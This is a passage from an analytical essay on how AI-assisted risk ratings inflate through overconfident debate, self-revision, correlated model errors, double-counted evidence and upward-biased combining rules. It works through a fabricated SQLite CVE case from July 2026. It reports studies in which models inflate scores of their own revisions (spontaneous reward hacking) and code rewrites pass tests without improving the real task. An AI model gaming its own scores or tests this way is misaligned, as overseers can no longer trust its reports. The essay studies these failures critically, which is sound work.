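A rise in confidence is earned if accuracy rises with it. Write c₁ and c₂ for average confidence in the verdict before and after a review, and a₁ and a₂ for the share of verdicts that are right. Then

added overconfidence = ( c₂ − c₁ ) − ( a₂ − a₁ )

Qwen3's accuracy on the causal questions rose by 5.25 points. If its average confidence had, hypothetically, risen from 90% to 98%, the accuracy gain would have justified 5.25 points of that increase but not the other 2.75. In the policy debates, half of the debaters win each time, so accuracy can't rise and none of the 10.34-point increase in confidence was justified. However, a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated even if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

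A repeat-review test can measure how much overconfidence a discussion adds to risk ratings if the team knows which findings are real. If a discussion with another model raises confidence by 10 points and accuracy by 2, while a blind repeat changes neither, the discussion has added 8 points of overconfidence.

The team should also check whether confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones, because the averages can match even when it doesn't. Ji (2026) checked this in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, using GPT-5.5 Chat, a newer model than those in the other debate experiments. Three copies of the model took the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert, and judged whether a fixed set of evidence supported a claim. They answered separately, read each other's arguments and answered again. The tests covered 1,950 examples from six collections.

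A copy's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether its verdict was right. Verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those with 60% to 70%. The second-round arguments were mostly close in meaning to what the copies had already written, so confidence persisted without much new reasoning to support it. Ji doesn't report whether confidence rose on average, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Chat becomes more confident the way the older debaters did.

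The discussion made confidence a little more informative. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time in the first round and 60.6% in the second, where chance would give 50%. On one collection, copies that could see the full history of the discussion were 83.6% accurate, compared with 78.8% for copies that couldn't. Hiding earlier text keeps a second opinion independent, but it can also leave out a useful observation.

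### Scores that rise as a text is revised

Models often revise a text as well as rate it. In self-refinement, a model writes something, criticises it, rewrites it and scores the new version. A model might revise a vulnerability report this way before sending it on. Because the text changes between passes, a higher score isn't necessarily inflation, and an outside rating is needed to tell whether the text got better.

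*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays five times, with the same model used to write and score the revisions. GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above those of human readers, who thought the last versions had got worse. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores also improved in later revisions.

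The researchers also asked a copy of the GPT-3.5 judge to score each essay without seeing the earlier versions or comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the excess came from the shared history rather than general leniency. The judge may have credited the essays for following its own advice. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' was no longer statistically significant.

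*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in translation, constrained writing and mathematics. GPT-4 initially scored its own Yoruba-to-English translations 8.1 points higher than a human rater did on a 25-point scale, and 14.6 points higher after ten rounds of revision. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The human rater saw no measurable improvement in either model's translations.

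Part of this growth comes from the procedure, which kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. If ten versions are equally good and the model scores each with some random error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, even if the model doesn't favour its own work. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any revising. When Mixtral picked its favourite from a set of its own translations, it overrated its pick by 12.4 points with one candidate and by 18.5 with 32.

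Outside feedback reduced the excess and improved the translations. It came from a checker with access to a correct translation, so it gave the model new information.

The problem persists in newer work on programs that rewrite code. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, which found that 73.8% of attempts to speed up one kind of code and 46.8% of attempts on another set of problems improved the test score without improving the real task. The score came from running tests, not from a model's own judgment, so the result shows that repeated revision can exploit an imperfect measure. It does not show that models still rate their own writing more favorably as they revise it.

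### Hardening a verdict that something is safe

The same process can make a model too sure that something is harmless, because it can raise confidence in the first answer whether or not that answer is alarming. Gemma, for example, became more confident in whichever latitude it had chosen. If a model first labels the debug file "not a vulnerability" and has to explain why, it may write that the folder is probably private and that the token has probably expired. Its next rating then rests partly on these two unchecked guesses.

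One of Xu and colleagues' examples comes close to this. A Yoruba sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 translated it as healthy rats developing diabetes. A human scored the translation −11, where 0 means no errors, and GPT-4 at first agreed. After two rewordings that left the mistake in place, the human's score was still −11, but GPT-4's was 0. This single translation illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often models clear real hazards in this way.

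A false "safe" is also harder to notice than a false "Critical", because maintainers complain about needless alarms, but a finding that a model has cleared usually leaves the queue. A team that tracks only average ratings could also miss drift toward "safe", because falls in some ratings can cancel rises in others. The Martingale Score would detect this drift, but a more direct test is to give the second pass real flaws that the first pass cleared. If the second pass clears 45 of 50 such flaws again and its average confidence in "safe" rises from 80% to 95%, the review has corrected five mistakes but made the other 45 harder to find.

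## When the same evidence is counted several times

People trust a finding more when three reviewers call it real than when one does. This assumes that each reviewer confirms real flaws more often than false ones, and that the reviewers judge separately, so one reviewer's mistake about a flaw doesn't make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, every confirmation raises the probability that the flaw is real, and a few mediocre reviewers can together be reliable.

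Review chains often violate the second premise. The reviewers may have read the same summary, relied on the same source or come from the same model family. They then agree partly for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and anyone who treats their verdicts as independent is counting the same evidence several times. Confidence can rise when somebody combines the verdicts, even if no single reviewer becomes more confident.

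### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P ( evidence | claim true ) / P ( evidence | claim false )

Bayes' rule says how to combine the two:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

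Suppose 10% of a model's suspicions about debug files are correct, and a reviewer confirms 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds that a suspicion is correct from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A second independent confirmation raises the odds to 16:9 (64%), and a third raises them to 64:9 (88%).

If the second and third reviewers only repeated the first, the probability is still 31%. Their repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would have repeated the finding whether or not the flaw was real. A team that believed the 88% figure would expect about one in eight such findings to be false, when nearly seven in ten would be.

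Weak reviewers add little even when they judge separately. In the compliance test described earlier, GPT-4.1's agreement with a label it couldn't see had a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. Three separate confirmations with that ratio would raise a 10% probability only to about 15%.

Double counting can also make a wrong "safe" rating look almost certain. If the reviewer in the example rejects a finding, the likelihood ratio is 1/4. A finding that started at 50% probability drops to 20% after one rejection, but to 1.5% if the team counts that rejection three times.

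### Reviewers who are partly independent

Most reviewers fall somewhere between copying and judging separately. A simple model assumes that a later reviewer follows the first with probability c and otherwise judges separately. After the first reviewer has confirmed a finding, each further confirmation has a likelihood ratio of

( c + (1 − c) × 0.8 ) / ( c + (1 − c) × 0.2 )

When c is one half, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. It falls so far below 4 because a follower confirms false findings as often as real ones. The chance that the second reviewer confirms a false finding triples from 20% to 60%.

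| How often later reviewers follow the first | After one confirmation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| Half the time | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 31% | 34% | 37% |
| Always | 31% | 31% | 31% |

In this model, a disagreement keeps its full strength, a likelihood ratio of 1/4, because a reviewer who rejects what the first reviewer confirmed can't have been following the first. One objection from a partly independent reviewer can therefore outweigh three confirmations from the same reviewer.

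A shared source also limits how much evidence repeated reviews can add. If all the reviewers work from a summary that makes one in five false findings look real to anyone who reads it, at least a fifth of the false findings will pass every review, no matter how many there are. The combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 5, and a finding that started with a 10% probability of being real can't rise above 36%.

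### How often models make the same mistake

Models that read the evidence separately can still misread it in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models' answers to multiple-choice questions by vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95% of the time, so the shared errors made the vote less accurate.

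At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes from this that the group "knows" the answer. That is doubtful, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

Two models can also give the same wrong answer because it is a common mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this from agreement caused by similarity between the two models. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. They compare this count with a baseline calculated from the pair's error rates and from how strongly all the other models converge on one wrong answer to that question. They attribute any agreement above the baseline to the pair's similarity.

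This baseline helps test whether two models are unusually alike. A team that wants to know how much a second verdict adds needs the two models' total agreement on errors, because a report that misleads both does the same damage whether or not it misleads every other model.

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more shared errors between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found more between accurate models, so two strong models from rival companies may still make the same mistakes. This may be partly because accurate models err mostly on hard questions, and the paper notes that they may also prefer wrong answers close to the right one. It lists LLM judges among the uses affected. A judge that shares a model's misconception will presumably accept the model's mistake, although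 the agreement rates don't measure how judges score.

Forecasts allow a rough estimate of how many separate opinions a group of models provides. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations ranged from 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771, and leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. If n forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging

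n / ( 1 + (n − 1) × r )

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.771 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, the range the paper cites for human crowds, are worth 1.9 to 2.5.

The human range comes from other research, presumably on different questions, so the gap is only approximate. Some events surprise everyone, which makes errors correlate even among independent forecasters. GPT-4o is older than the leading models of late 2026, and none of these measurements used risk ratings.

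### Where the qualifiers disappear

A team can discount repeated evidence only if it notices the repetition. This tends to be hard when a claim passes through a chain of retellings, because each one can omit where the claim came from and how sure its source was.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared AI summaries of scientific papers with the papers themselves and, for some articles, with summaries by medical experts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times as likely as the experts to oversimplify. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* reports inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, which is a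 maximum, not an average. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) reports that the summaries exaggerated partly by leaving out qualifiers.

Live Science reports that models prompted to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralise as models asked for a simple summary. Newer models also did worse than older ones, though all the models tested predate the leading models of late 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which scientists and science reporters also frequently exaggerated findings.

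The study covers single summaries of research papers. Its results suggest, without showing directly, that qualifiers would also vanish from risk findings and that the losses would add up along a chain. A stage that reads only a summary can't restore a "may" that the summary left out. If each of three successive summaries dropped a given qualifier 30% of the time, the chance of its surviving all three would be

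0.7³ ≈ 34%

In the access-token example, suppose the finder's full note also said that the file exists only if debugging is switched on, and that the finder hadn't opened it. Nearly everything disappears at the first retelling:

| What the finder knew | Where it disappears | What the next reader is likely to think |
|---|---|---|
| The file "may" contain a token | The summary: "exposes tokens" | The file does contain tokens |
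| Only if debugging is switched on | The summary | The file is always there |
| Confidence of 50% | The summary | Nothing; the reviewer supplies 80% |
| Nobody has opened the file | The summary | Somebody has looked |
| The reviewer read only the summary | The approval: "confirmed" | Two people found the problem separately |

The last loss makes one source look like two, and the finder can even end up citing itself. If it scans the same code next month with access to the company's tickets, it may come across "Critical, confirmed" and cite that ticket as support for its new rating, even though the ticket is based on the finder's first note.

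### Fabricated flaws in SQLite

Public records of a case from July 2026 show much of this. A new repository on the code-sharing site GitHub held a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. Some became CVE records, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of software flaws from which NVD takes its list. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a report from the security company JFrog, counted 55 advisories by the GitHub account behind the repository and concluded that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug.

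The evidence is strongest for the six SQLite records the report examines in detail. JFrog compared each with the source code, compiled the official versions and ran the published attack under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks caused a memory error. One record cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines in the version it named. Another described a repair to a file that hadn't changed between the two releases in question.

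The report's wording about the rest of the batch is firmer than the published evidence. It opens with "we believe" and ends with "completely fabricated", but gives no tests for those CVEs. Hipp (2026), SQLite's author, said in the forum post *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that random sampling hadn't turned up a valid one but that nobody he knew of had gone through them all. The figure of 55 also counts advisories in the repository. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that only some of them had reached the official CVE site, so fewer than 54 fabrications may have entered the national database.

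### Who gave the score of 10

The record that scored 10 was CVE-2026-51302. According to the record, SQLite 3.41 kept using memory after releasing it, which could let a remote attacker "potentially execute arbitrary code". JFrog found that one of the two functions named in the record didn't exist in that version and that the other doesn't release any memory.

NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a log kept by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, has the times at which its system picked up each change. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) has the values. Together they give the following sequence:

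| July 2026 (UTC) | Organisation | Score | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27th, 15:41 | MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue | None | The description submitted |
| 27th, 16:34 | NVD | None | A copy of MITRE's record |
| 28th, 14:29 | Probably CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 9.8 | The record and the published attack code |
| 29th, 00:27 | Red Hat, a software vendor | 10.0 | The same description |
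| 29th, 08:59 | NCSC-NL | 10.0 | Red Hat's page |

Hipp says MITRE accepted the claim without contacting SQLite's developers. Coopersmith says MITRE and most others who assign CVE numbers to outside code "operate on the honor system" because they often lack the money or access to reproduce a flaw.

Berger writes that NVD flagged the records as critical and that CISA agreed, but both ratings probably came from CISA. The 9.8 was added together with a weakness type, and NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) credits CISA with the weakness type for another record in the batch. For the record that reached 10, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) said "NVD assessment not yet provided". That line isn't conclusive, because it concerns version 4.0 of CVSS and the 9.8 uses version 3.1. But NVD had also cut back its own scoring. Black Duck's *NVD Changes 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, reports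 that since April NVD has given priority to flaws already under attack, software used by the federal government and critical software. NVD also displays scores from other organisations, and a reader can easily mistake one of these for a second opinion from NVD.

The data that came with the 9.8 rating also included a note that attack code existed. The repository did contain some, but when JFrog ran it, nothing crashed. Berger points out that no step in the current system requires anyone to run such code.

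One person had looked at the program by then. On the morning of 28 July, Nair (2026) opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, in Red Hat's bug tracker, asking the maintainers of SQLite for Fedora, a version of Linux, to deal with another record from the batch. The maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, read the code, failed to reproduce the crash and called that record and a further one "completely bogus". He wrote this more than an hour before the first score appeared on CVE-2026-51302, and about eleven hours before Red Hat scored it 10.0. His warning concerned other record numbers, and it evidently didn't reach whoever rated CVE-2026-51302.

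### Whether the rating rose or only gained authority

The severity score rose by 0.2 points, from 9.8 to 10.0, because Red Hat set Scope to Changed. The other seven CVSS metrics have the same values in both scores. Red Hat justified its Critical rating by saying that an attacker could run code remotely, which is a serious harm but doesn't show that the attack crosses a security boundary. The models in the CVSS study made the same error, though the records don't show whether a person or a model chose Red Hat's Scope value.

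This small rise is poor evidence of rating inflation. Red Hat had imported the description on 27 July, before any score existed, so it may have rated the flaw without seeing the 9.8. In that case, the two scores were based independently on the same false description. The main error came from accepting that description as true, and it was already in the first score.

The claim came to sound much more authoritative and certain as organisations repeated it. Red Hat imported text with the words "potentially execute arbitrary code", but used "Arbitrary code execution" in the title of its *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026). It also dropped "potentially" in a later paragraph, which is preserved in the Dutch log. In its advisory of 29 July, NCSC-NL (2026) added that SQLite's makers had released updates to fix the flaw in version 3.41. The CVE description mentions no fix and lists 3.41 as the vulnerable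 version.

OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists three advisories that all trace back to one GitHub repository: the CVE record, the repository itself and NVD's page. For CVE-2026-51304, NVD tags what appears to be the same repository as a "Third Party Advisory", although the claim began there.

By 29 July, a security team could find the claim under the names of MITRE, NVD, CISA, Red Hat and NCSC-NL. If the team started with a 10% probability that the claim was true and counted each name as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, it would reach 99%. But none of the five had published an observation of the flaw. When an organisation passes on almost any well-formed report, its repetition of a claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the estimate.

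The score came down once people examined the code. Berger saw Red Hat's 10.0 drop to 7.6 within a day, and MITRE withdrew the record on 31 July. Copies took longer to change. OpenCVE's page still has 10.0 Critical in its heading, above the withdrawal notice. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297* (2026), which covers another record, shows that the software company SUSE's file still rated it "important" hours after MITRE rejected it. SUSE had told Hipp that it ran many of the records through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated, so in this case an AI reviewer moved the assessment in the right direction.

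The correction also lost qualifiers as it was repeated. JFrog's evidence that AI wrote the advisories is the output of GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, and JFrog's report says that the advisories "may be" AI products. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), a news article based on that report, states that 54 "were AI-invented". It also refers to six critical flaws, whereas JFrog's table rates three Critical and three High. NCSC-NL's withdrawal notice says that a language model "very probably" hallucinated the flaw, but the notice's change log omits "very probably".

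The evidence that the flaws were false is much stronger than the evidence that an AI invented them. Khartskhaev and JFrog both examined CVE-2026-51296, apparently without knowing of each other's work. Each read the code and tried the attack, and neither found a memory error. Red Hat later reported in its *CVE-2026-51300* that it had done its own analysis of another record and found its products unaffected. Each of these checks could have found a real flaw if there had been one, so each should get its own likelihood ratio.

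## Rules for combining ratings that push them upward

The final rating can be too high even if every reviewer judges separately and without upward bias, because some ways of combining several ratings into one give more weight to the high ones.

### Keeping the highest rating

The maximum rule keeps the highest rating that any pass gave. Suppose a flaw deserves a 5.0, and each pass gives a score that is right on average but scatters around 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the result depends on the number of passes:

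| Passes | Average of the highest score | Chance that at least one reaches High (7.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 21% |

Repeated runs of one model are rarely independent, so taking the highest score raises the rating less than it would if they were. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had three models judge five times whether each piece of hardware code met its specification, and each gave five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of the pieces. However, yes-or-no verdicts can hide small differences that would show up in a score. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of r, the expected rise is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, the highest of five scores averages 5.6 instead of 6.2.

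A rule that rejects code if any reviewer objects works in the same way. In Mahmud's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected 5.3% of correct modules, Gemini 3.8 Flash 13.2% and GPT-5.4 28.9%. Together, the three would reject between 28.9% and 47.4% of correct modules, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. They would catch no more bugs than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, which caught every bug in the tests.

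Pooling the findings of several scans also accumulates errors. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026, five times each on ten small programs. They compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner made by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, whereas 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared only once. By their counts, a single round of runs produced about 71 unmatched findings on average, so pooling five rounds more than doubled that number, while the matched findings grew by at most 14%. Unmatched findings aren't necessarily false. One appeared in every run and was probably a flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed.

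A high label is also weak evidence that a finding is real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from a different model family labelled 70.0% of their correct findings Major or Critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. On these figures, a correct finding was only about 1.3 times as likely as a false one to get a high label, though some of the "false" findings may have been real, pre-existing defects.

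Taking the maximum makes more sense when the ratings describe different harms. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) sets the overall risk of a medical answer to the severity of its worst category. An answer that tells a patient to stop taking insulin is catastrophic, however harmless the rest of it is. Even here, errors in rating each category push the maximum up, and this effect grows with the number of categories.

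### Reviewers who may raise a rating but not lower it

A review process can follow the maximum rule without anyone having chosen it. If each reviewer may raise the recorded rating but not lower it, the rating after five passes is the highest of the five scores. In the example above, the second pass raises the rating by 0.56 points on average, the third by 0.28, the fourth by 0.18 and the fifth by 0.13.

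This is rating inflation as defined earlier, even though each reviewer's own scores average 5.0. A repeat-review test should therefore store both the reviewer's own score and the score that goes on record. Otherwise the team may blame the reviewers for a rise that the rule caused.

A softer version of the rule, in which reviewers move the record halfway to their own score if that score is higher and otherwise leave it alone, still adds 0.28 points on the second pass. The rule also prevents reviewers from correcting scores that are too high. Under it, Red Hat couldn't have lowered its score for the fabricated SQLite flaw from 10.0 to 7.6.

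### Caution that multiplies

Ratings can also rise when each stage makes a cautious assumption about a different part of the problem. Suppose the expected loss from the debug file is the number of tokens exposed, times the chance that somebody misuses each one, times the cost of each misuse. Each of three stages estimates one factor and picks a value that, by its own estimate, has only a 5% chance of being too low.

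Assume that the factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that they have equal spread. A 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the three excesses add up, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √3:

3 × 1.645 / √3 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations

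If a loss is the product of three independent, lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile five times its median, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives an estimate of 125 times the median loss. That is about the 99.8th percentile of the loss. The true 95th percentile is only about 16 times the median, so an estimate presented as the 95th percentile would be nearly eight times too high.

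Rules that push combined ratings upward were already in dispute in environmental regulation in the 1980s. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that doubling each of five factors that are multiplied together makes a risk estimate 32 times too high. They also criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for basing its cancer estimates on the most sensitive animals tested, a maximum rule whose upward bias grew with the number of species tested.

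Their larger complaint was that uneven caution puts risks in the wrong order. If chemical A is twice as dangerous as B, but regulators overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators may control B when they should control A.

*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) applied the criticism to the clean-up of polluted sites. The EPA wanted no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed to face a risk above its goal, but according to the paper, the agency's methods led to far stricter clean-ups. Bogen's *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) gave a general treatment of the effect, also called "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of factors, how uncertain they are and which percentile the assessor picks. Cullen's *Measures of Compounding Conservatism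 in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994) compared the two measures used in the example above, the percentile reached and the ratio to the intended estimate. In five published analyses, the effect was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

### The case for erring on the high side

Defenders of cautious assumptions replied that the critics were exaggerating too. Some critics had multiplied each factor's 5% chance of being underestimated, which for five factors gives a 1 in 3 million chance that the final estimate is too low. Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), objected that this counts only the cases in which all five factors are underestimated, when one bad underestimate can be enough. His own figure of about 1 in 500 is for three factors, so it can't be compared directly with theirs. With five lognormal factors of equal spread, the chance is about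 1 in 8,500, still hundreds of times higher than the critics' figure.

Another reply is that when a quantity is very uncertain, a few extreme possibilities can pull its mean far above its median. In Finkel's example, each of three factors could be 100 times too high or too low, and the mean of their product is well above its 95th percentile. A regulator who used that percentile would understate the average harm while appearing cautious.

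The strongest argument for rules that push ratings upward is that a missed catastrophe may do far more harm than a false alarm. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (National Academies, 1994) compares the problem to catching a plane, where most people would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late. One committee member wrote it to represent a group whose proposal the full committee didn't endorse. The proposal would have made it easier to adopt a more cautious assumption than a less cautious one, which is a milder form of a rule that only allows ratings to be raised.

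How cautious an estimate should be depends on how bad it is to underestimate the risk compared with overestimating it. Finkel notes that choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. According to a National Academies discussion, Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should balance the consequences of both errors instead of trying to avoid only one.

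### Putting the caution in the action threshold

Page's argument justifies acting on a small risk, but it doesn't justify describing the risk as large. If acting prevents the harm, a team should act when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / ( cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss )

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 5%. A 10% chance that the debug file exposes a usable token is then enough reason to cancel the token, and the assessor can still record 10% without raising the rating to "Critical, confirmed" to get it cancelled.

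If the raters are cautious as well, the team will act on less likely findings than it intended. Suppose the threshold is 5%, but two earlier stages have each doubled the probability to be safe. The team will then act on findings with a true probability as low as 1.25%, as if a miss were 79 times as bad as a false alarm. If only some findings passed through both stages, the team will also treat equal risks differently. The team can avoid both problems by allowing for caution only once, when it sets the threshold.

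The National Academies appendix argues that decision-makers who see only a central estimate can't add a sensible safety margin, because they don't know what they need to be safe from. This is a good objection to reporting a single number. If the debug file most likely deserves a 5.5 but has a 10% chance of deserving a 9.1, a bare "5.5" leaves out the case that matters most. Assessors should instead report both scores with their probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted assessors to report a range with probabilities, although they wanted regulators to act on the expected value.

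The maximum rule can be useful for deciding what to examine. If opening a file takes a minute, one High from any reviewer may be reason enough to open it, but the label should be assigned only after the file has been examined.

When checking takes a lot of effort, a stricter rule may be better. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool AI reduced alerts from its LLM judges. For most kinds of failure, a case now reaches the analysts' main queue only if the same judge fails it on every one of several runs. Split verdicts stay on record at lower priority. The company also changed some judge models and rewrote scoring guides in which any one checklist item could trigger a failure.

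On a test set of 2,482 cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The published totals don't show how much of this improvement came from requiring unanimity. The new system also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set, but those cases were synthetic and deliberately unambiguous. If each run independently has a 50% chance of flagging a subtler failure, five runs will all flag it only 3% of the time.

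### The mean and the median

When the same evidence is rated repeatedly, taking the mean or median avoids the upward push that comes from taking the maximum. In the opening example, both average 5.0 regardless of the number of passes, and more passes make a false High less likely. Neither removes an error that all the reviewers share.

The mean and median differ when one reviewer disagrees strongly. Four scores of 5.0 and one of 9.0 have a mean of 5.8 and a median of 5.0. The median is better if the fifth reviewer is just harsh, but it discards the best evidence in the case if that reviewer is the only one who opened the file.

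The legal benchmark *DLawBench* (2026) uses the median score of three judges. When two judges score a requirement as met (1) and one scores it as unmet (0), the median is 1, matching the majority, while the mean is 0.67, a score none of them gave. *DLawBench* compared the two rules on 168,383 panel scores. In two categories that depend heavily on professional judgment, using the mean would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

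*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined judgments from reworded versions of the same prompt under several rules and compared the results with human scores on three datasets. The mean had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 on all three, and the most common score had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47. A rule that required more than half of the judgments to agree did best, at 0.55 to 0.63, but it appears to have benefited from leaving out disputed cases. When the researchers used the mean for those cases, the rule's correlation fell below that of the mean alone on two of the three datasets. A risk team can't leave out its disputed findings. Correlation also wouldn't reveal inflation that raised every score equally.

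Averaging helps more when the judges have different biases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three judges had 37.0% less bias than a single judge when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. The judges in each group used different models and could also have different prompts and scales.

Some systems, such as *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring social harms, combine ratings with a formula that lies between the mean and the maximum. Such a formula still pushes noisy ratings upward, and more so the closer it is to the maximum.

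### Whether confidence can exceed its weakest support

In their July position paper, *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) use the term "trust inflation" for overall confidence that exceeds the reliability of the weakest signal behind it. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. Averaging these scores gives 0.79, while taking the minimum gives 0.41. They recommend the minimum, the stricter rule, as the default for safety-critical evaluation, and they want every evaluator to declare which rule it uses.

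The minimum is a sound upper limit when every condition has to hold. If the four scores were probabilities, the chance that all four conditions hold couldn't exceed 0.41. But it could be lower. If the conditions were independent, it would be

0.92 × 0.41 × 0.95 × 0.88 ≈ 0.32

and, depending on how they are related, it could be as low as 0.16. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic answer consistent with the four numbers, although Gilda and Gilda call it the conservative endpoint.

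Taking the minimum rating is too strict for separate pieces of evidence about the same claim. If a claim starts at 50% and two independent tests would each raise it to 70%, together they raise it to about 84%, and this higher rating isn't inflation. Gilda and Gilda recommend a probabilistic combination when signals are independent. However, they also cap evidence from LLM judges at 0.70 and apply the cap to any suite that includes such evidence alongside controlled human evaluation. Adding a model's opinion to a strong human study would then lower the permitted confidence.

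Gilda and Gilda's evidence from public leaderboards shows that the rule changes rankings but doesn't establish that it improves them. Among 54 models tested on ten scenarios, no model was in both the top five by mean score and the top five by lowest score. But a minimum depends heavily on whichever test produces the lowest numbers, and one translation measure had scores as low as 0.26. They acknowledge that they have no large-scale validation.

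In the debug-file chain, the rule would have prevented one of the mistakes. An attack requires that the file holds a token and that an outsider can reach the file. While the probability that it holds a token is 50%, confidence in the attack can't exceed 50%, however sure a reviewer is that an outsider can reach it. But the limit has to be based on the current probability of each condition. If somebody opens the file and finds a token, the probability of that condition rises to nearly 100%, and a rule that took the minimum of all past ratings would wrongly keep it at 50%.

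## Checks that tie a rating to evidence

A team would learn more by opening the debug file than by collecting more opinions about it. But it can't test every suspicion at once, so it also needs rules for rating the ones it hasn't tested yet. One option is an evidence-anchored rubric, a scoring guide in which each level requires the rater to cite a specific kind of evidence.

### A rubric for the debug file

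The rubric below uses the CVSS scores calculated earlier for the file, plus a score for a token that opens only limited data.

| Level | What somebody must have observed | What the rater must quote | What would lower the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.0) | The file holds no token, or the service rejects the token | The file's contents or the rejection | Nothing |
| Low (3.3) | The service accepts the token, which opens only limited data, and any account on the machine can read the file | The line with the token, the service's reply and the file's permissions | The service rejects the token |
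| Medium (5.5) | As for Low, but the token opens confidential data | The reply that lists the data | The data turn out to be of little value |
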